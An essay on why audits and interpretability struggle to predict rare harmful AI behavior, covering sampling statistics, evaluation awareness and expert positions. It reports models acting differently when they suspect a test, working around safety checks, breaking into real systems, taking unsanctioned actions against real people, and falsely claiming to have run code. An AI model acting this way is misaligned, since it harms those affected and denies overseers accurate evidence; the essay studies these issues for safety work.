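An auditor wants to know whether a model would cause serious harm in some unusual situation, before that situation arises. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes audits, which check a model for worrying tendencies before release, from monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. Unlike an investigator, who can work with an explanation of what has already happened, an auditor has to predict what the model will do.

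Tests alone predict rare behavior poorly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions, in which one model probes Mythos 5.1 in a simulated scenario and another scores its behavior. Separately, Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. An audit of 4,100 inputs drawn at random from ordinary use would miss a one-in-10,000 behavior 66% of the time.

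Auditors therefore choose scenarios that seem likely to bring out bad behavior, which works only if they think of the right ones. Anthropic lists several kinds of scenario that its audit covers thinly, including very long tasks, work alongside other models and non-English conversations.

The choice of scenario can change the measured rate by orders of magnitude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. The search found four cases, or one in 120 million, in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems after a mistake connected supposedly simulated tests to the internet. An earlier search had already found three of the four among 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, all from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. In a cybersecurity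 test run by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These rates aren't strictly comparable, because the models and the standards for counting an incident differ, but the lowest rate would still have been a very poor guide to what happened in AISI's test.

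### Models that suspect a test

Better test scenarios help less if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it, so this figure doesn't mean that 96% of the results were worthless. But suppose the same share applied to an audit of 4,100 sessions, and that the model always behaved well when it considered the possibility of a test. Only 164 sessions would then provide evidence about its behavior elsewhere. Finding no failures in 4,100 independent sessions puts the failure rate below 0.07% with 95% confidence, but finding none in 164 only puts it below 1.8%. Running more tests of the same kind would be an inefficient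 way to lower that bound, since 24 out of every 25 would add no evidence.

A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic looks for this with tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge model scores how clearly the readings link the suspicion to a specific choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes results showing this link in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the suspicion changes the model's behavior, or even whether it makes the behavior better or worse.

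A model that recognizes a test might behave unusually well, or it might behave badly because it decides that nothing it does will have real consequences. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that the setting is simulated. Good behavior in a test that the model recognizes is weaker evidence, since the test may be the only reason the model behaved well.

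### A rare failure in the last 1%

An explanation of a model's internals could in principle cover situations that testers never create. But current explanations are incomplete, and even a small unexplained remainder can contain everything an auditor is looking for.

Suppose an explanation predicts a model's output correctly on 99% of inputs and never predicts anything harmful. In a million inputs, it will be wrong about 10,000 times. If the model does something harmful on one input in a million, that case will be just one of the 10,000 errors. The explanation's accuracy therefore shows only that the harm rate is at most 1%.

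The auditor also can't assume that an explanation's errors are scattered at random. Researchers usually fit explanations to common behavior, so the explanations are likely to be least accurate on unusual inputs, just as the circuits for GPT-2's two-name task were least accurate on inputs the model got wrong.

Other average scores are just as insensitive to rare events. If an explanation of a language model left out a mechanism that raised the loss by 10 on one token in a million, the average loss would change by 0.00001. The most faithful version of the parameter decomposition, with all its pieces kept, changed the loss by about 0.01, a thousand times as much.

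A more accurate explanation would lower the upper limit on the harm rate, but someone has to confirm its accuracy. The obvious way is to compare the explanation's predictions with real runs of the network. The table shows how many runs this takes for 95% confidence if every prediction matches.

| Inputs predicted correctly | Highest possible harm rate | Matching runs needed | Harmful outputs per billion queries at that rate |
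|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 99.9999% | 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 99.9999999% | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

If an auditor ran the model 3 million times and found no harmful outputs, that would put the harm rate below one in a million without any explanation of the model. So an explanation supported only by its agreement with random runs can't offer more assurance about rare harm than the runs themselves. Any extra assurance has to come from the network's structure, through a proof or a well-supported argument about what the unexplained parts can do.

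### When the remainder is harmless

An auditor can ignore a remainder that is too small to change the answer on any input. For example, if the explained part of a model always scores refusing a dangerous request at least 5 points above complying, and the unexplained part can change that difference by at most 3 points, the model will always refuse. Likewise, the unexplained part of the attention scores in the most closely studied Max-of-K network is too small to reverse the order of two numbers' scores.

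Even if the unexplained part has a small average effect, it can cause rare failures. Suppose its mean squared effect is 0.01, so its typical effect is 0.1 points. If the effects followed a normal distribution, one large enough to overcome a 5-point difference would practically never happen. But the same average is possible if the effect is 5 points on one input in 2,500 and zero on all the others, which would allow 400 failures per million inputs. The conclusion therefore depends on what the auditor knows about the most extreme cases.

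A large remainder can also be harmless if it has nothing to do with the behavior being audited. For example, nobody may be able to explain why a chess program prefers one good move to another. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether it ever makes an illegal move, provided that a separate, well-understood part of the program removes illegal moves before it chooses. The argument works because everything unexplained has to pass through a part the auditor understands. A language model has no such part for harm in general, because harm can take too many forms.

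Randomly changing a remainder can be a misleading test of whether it matters. In the parameter decomposition, random removals did far less damage than removals chosen by an adversary, and a rare input might have the same effect as the adversary's removals.

Fixing known failures makes the unexplained remainder more important. Suppose a model has 100 ways of failing, and its developers' tests and explanations reveal 99 of them. Once the developers fix those, the only failure left is the one their methods missed, so the share of the model's failures that those methods reveal drops from 99% to zero.

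Even then, a remainder can be useful if auditors can tell which inputs belong to it. Suppose an explanation is reliable on 99% of inputs and a tool flags the other 1%. A harmful behavior that occurs on one in a million inputs overall would then occur on one in 10,000 flagged inputs, so checking 30,000 answers to flagged prompts would set the same limit on its overall rate as checking 3 million answers to ordinary ones. Auditors would still have to screen about 3 million prompts to find 30,000 flagged ones. With 200-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, running the model on every prompt but generating answers only to the flagged ones would take about 82% less computation than answering them all. This reduction depends entirely on how reliable the explanation is for the other 99%.

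### Interpretability in real audits

In an exercise published in March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. The model was meant to exploit supposed biases in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team did not find it, and could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

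Discovering the model's objective was partly a forecast, because a team that knows the objective can predict how the model will respond to prompts nobody has tried, such as a request for a recipe in which chocolate doesn't belong. But the teams were asked to find the objective, not to estimate how often it would affect the model's behavior, and the model showed the behavior often enough that people could confirm it with a few prompts. Since the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, the exercise doesn't show how much they could have discovered from the weights alone. In an ordinary audit there may be nothing to find, so an auditor who finds nothing won't know whether the model is safe or the search was inadequate.

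Later in 2025, Anthropic used interpretability to study how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. Researchers suppressed internal representations associated with this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then reran the test scenarios. The model misbehaved more often when some of these representations were suppressed. This experiment comes close to what an auditor needs, since it gives an estimate of how the model would behave if it didn't recognize the test. It doesn't save computation, because researchers have to run the altered model on every scenario. The alteration might also change the model in ways unrelated to test recognition.

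The white-box work in 2026 system cards has mostly explained behavior researchers had already seen. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and other methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported in June that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal states indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. This was a warning about the kind of behavior AISI encountered in July. But an auditor can't infer how often a model will act recklessly in a new test from what it represents while doing so, and nothing in that finding implies a rate as high as 9 in 43.

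The system card for Mythos 5.1 gives a more detailed example. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which takes the model's activation at one token and describes it in words. A Claude model acting as investigator then looked for places where these descriptions differed from what the model had written in the transcript. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning.

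In one session, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run code. The descriptions at the tokens where it made this claim included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". A careful reader could have caught the false claim from the transcript alone, but the descriptions also provide evidence that the model represented the claim as an invention, which makes an innocent mistake less likely.

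Another example is more relevant to future behavior. In a simulated conversation lasting many months, the model supported a user who had become heavily dependent on it, and repeatedly encouraged the user to turn to other people and a therapist. The descriptions presented the conversation as a graded exercise, though nobody had mentioned grading. If the model behaved well because it thought it was being graded, it might behave worse with a real user. The descriptions don't show whether that was the reason. One way to find out would be to suppress the relevant representations, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment.

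In some transcripts, the readings suggested that the model had decided on a harmful action before it began reasoning about whether to take it. A tool that detected this could forecast the action shortly before it happened. But monitoring had already flagged these transcripts, and a fair test would need to include ordinary ones and count false alarms. If a harmful decision occurs in one transcript in 10,000, and the tool detects 90% of these decisions but also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless transcripts, only about one alarm in 112 would be real.

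The tool also can't reveal a failure that never appears in a transcript. It reads activations from completed runs, so it depends on the same scenarios as the tests and adds to their computation. Anthropic concluded that its findings did not indicate significant misalignment, but that conclusion covers only the transcripts it examined. In the same system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents rather than anything found inside the model.

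### How much of a model must an auditor understand?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the most prominent advocates of ambitious interpretability, wrote in an April 2025 essay that he hoped for an "MRI for AI" that could reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive. His target was to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also argues that opacity keeps AI out of some uses where the law requires an explanation for each decision. A tool that met his target would be very valuable, but it could still miss some problems. An auditor would face the same question about those, particularly if they were the rare ones.

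In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is a mistaken approach. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be much simpler. They expect the compression to preserve general patterns and lose unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

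This is a strong argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but a weaker one against a short explanation of a single property. Nobody can summarize rule 30's pattern, but there is a short proof of its average value over random starting rows. Unfortunately for auditors, "never causes serious harm" depends on all the unusual cases, so it is one of the properties least likely to have a short explanation.

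Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study a model from the top down, through patterns of activity across many neurons. They compare this to meteorology, which predicts the weather without tracing individual molecules. Angell and colleagues' refusal direction is a pattern of this kind. But a single direction is an extreme compression of a model, so the objection about unusual cases still applies if an auditor uses it to forecast behavior. Angell and colleagues avoided this problem by using the direction only to guide their sampling.

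Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, took a position between these two in May 2025. He argued that interpretability alone will not reliably detect deception in highly capable models, partly because current tools leave errors and partly because failing to find deception doesn't show that it is absent. He didn't expect purely behavioral methods to be reliable either, so he recommended using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

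The value of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail in the same cases. If behavioral tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an interpretability method misses 20%, both will miss only 2% if the misses are independent. If the interpretability method misses every model that the tests miss, both will miss 10%, and the method adds nothing to the tests. There is reason to expect some independence, because a model that behaves well only because it recognizes the test may still differ internally from one that would behave well anywhere. The Mythos 5.1 work gives less independence than it could, because Anthropic applied the internal tool mainly to transcripts that behavioral monitoring had selected.

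ARC's plan avoids the objection about human-sized explanations, because an algorithm would take the explanation as input and give the auditor an estimated probability of harm. The auditor could not check the explanation by reading it, since one as long as Kimi K3's list of weights would take about 89,000 years to read at one number per second. The auditor also could not check a probability of one in a billion by sampling. Auditors could partly check the algorithm by planting rare failures with known rates in test models, as Anthropic planted an objective, and seeing whether the algorithm estimated the rates correctly.

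ARC's approach would also have the auditor's algorithm explain why the model behaves well during training, rather than search for bad behavior. If the explanation were that the model is honest because it believes it is in training, the algorithm could predict dishonesty elsewhere without anyone having seen an example. Test awareness, which undermines ordinary audits, would then serve as evidence about the model. The explanation would have to distinguish this conditional honesty from unconditional honesty, though both produce the same outputs on every training input. ARC does not yet have an explanation that predicts the accuracy of a trained network with 432 weights.
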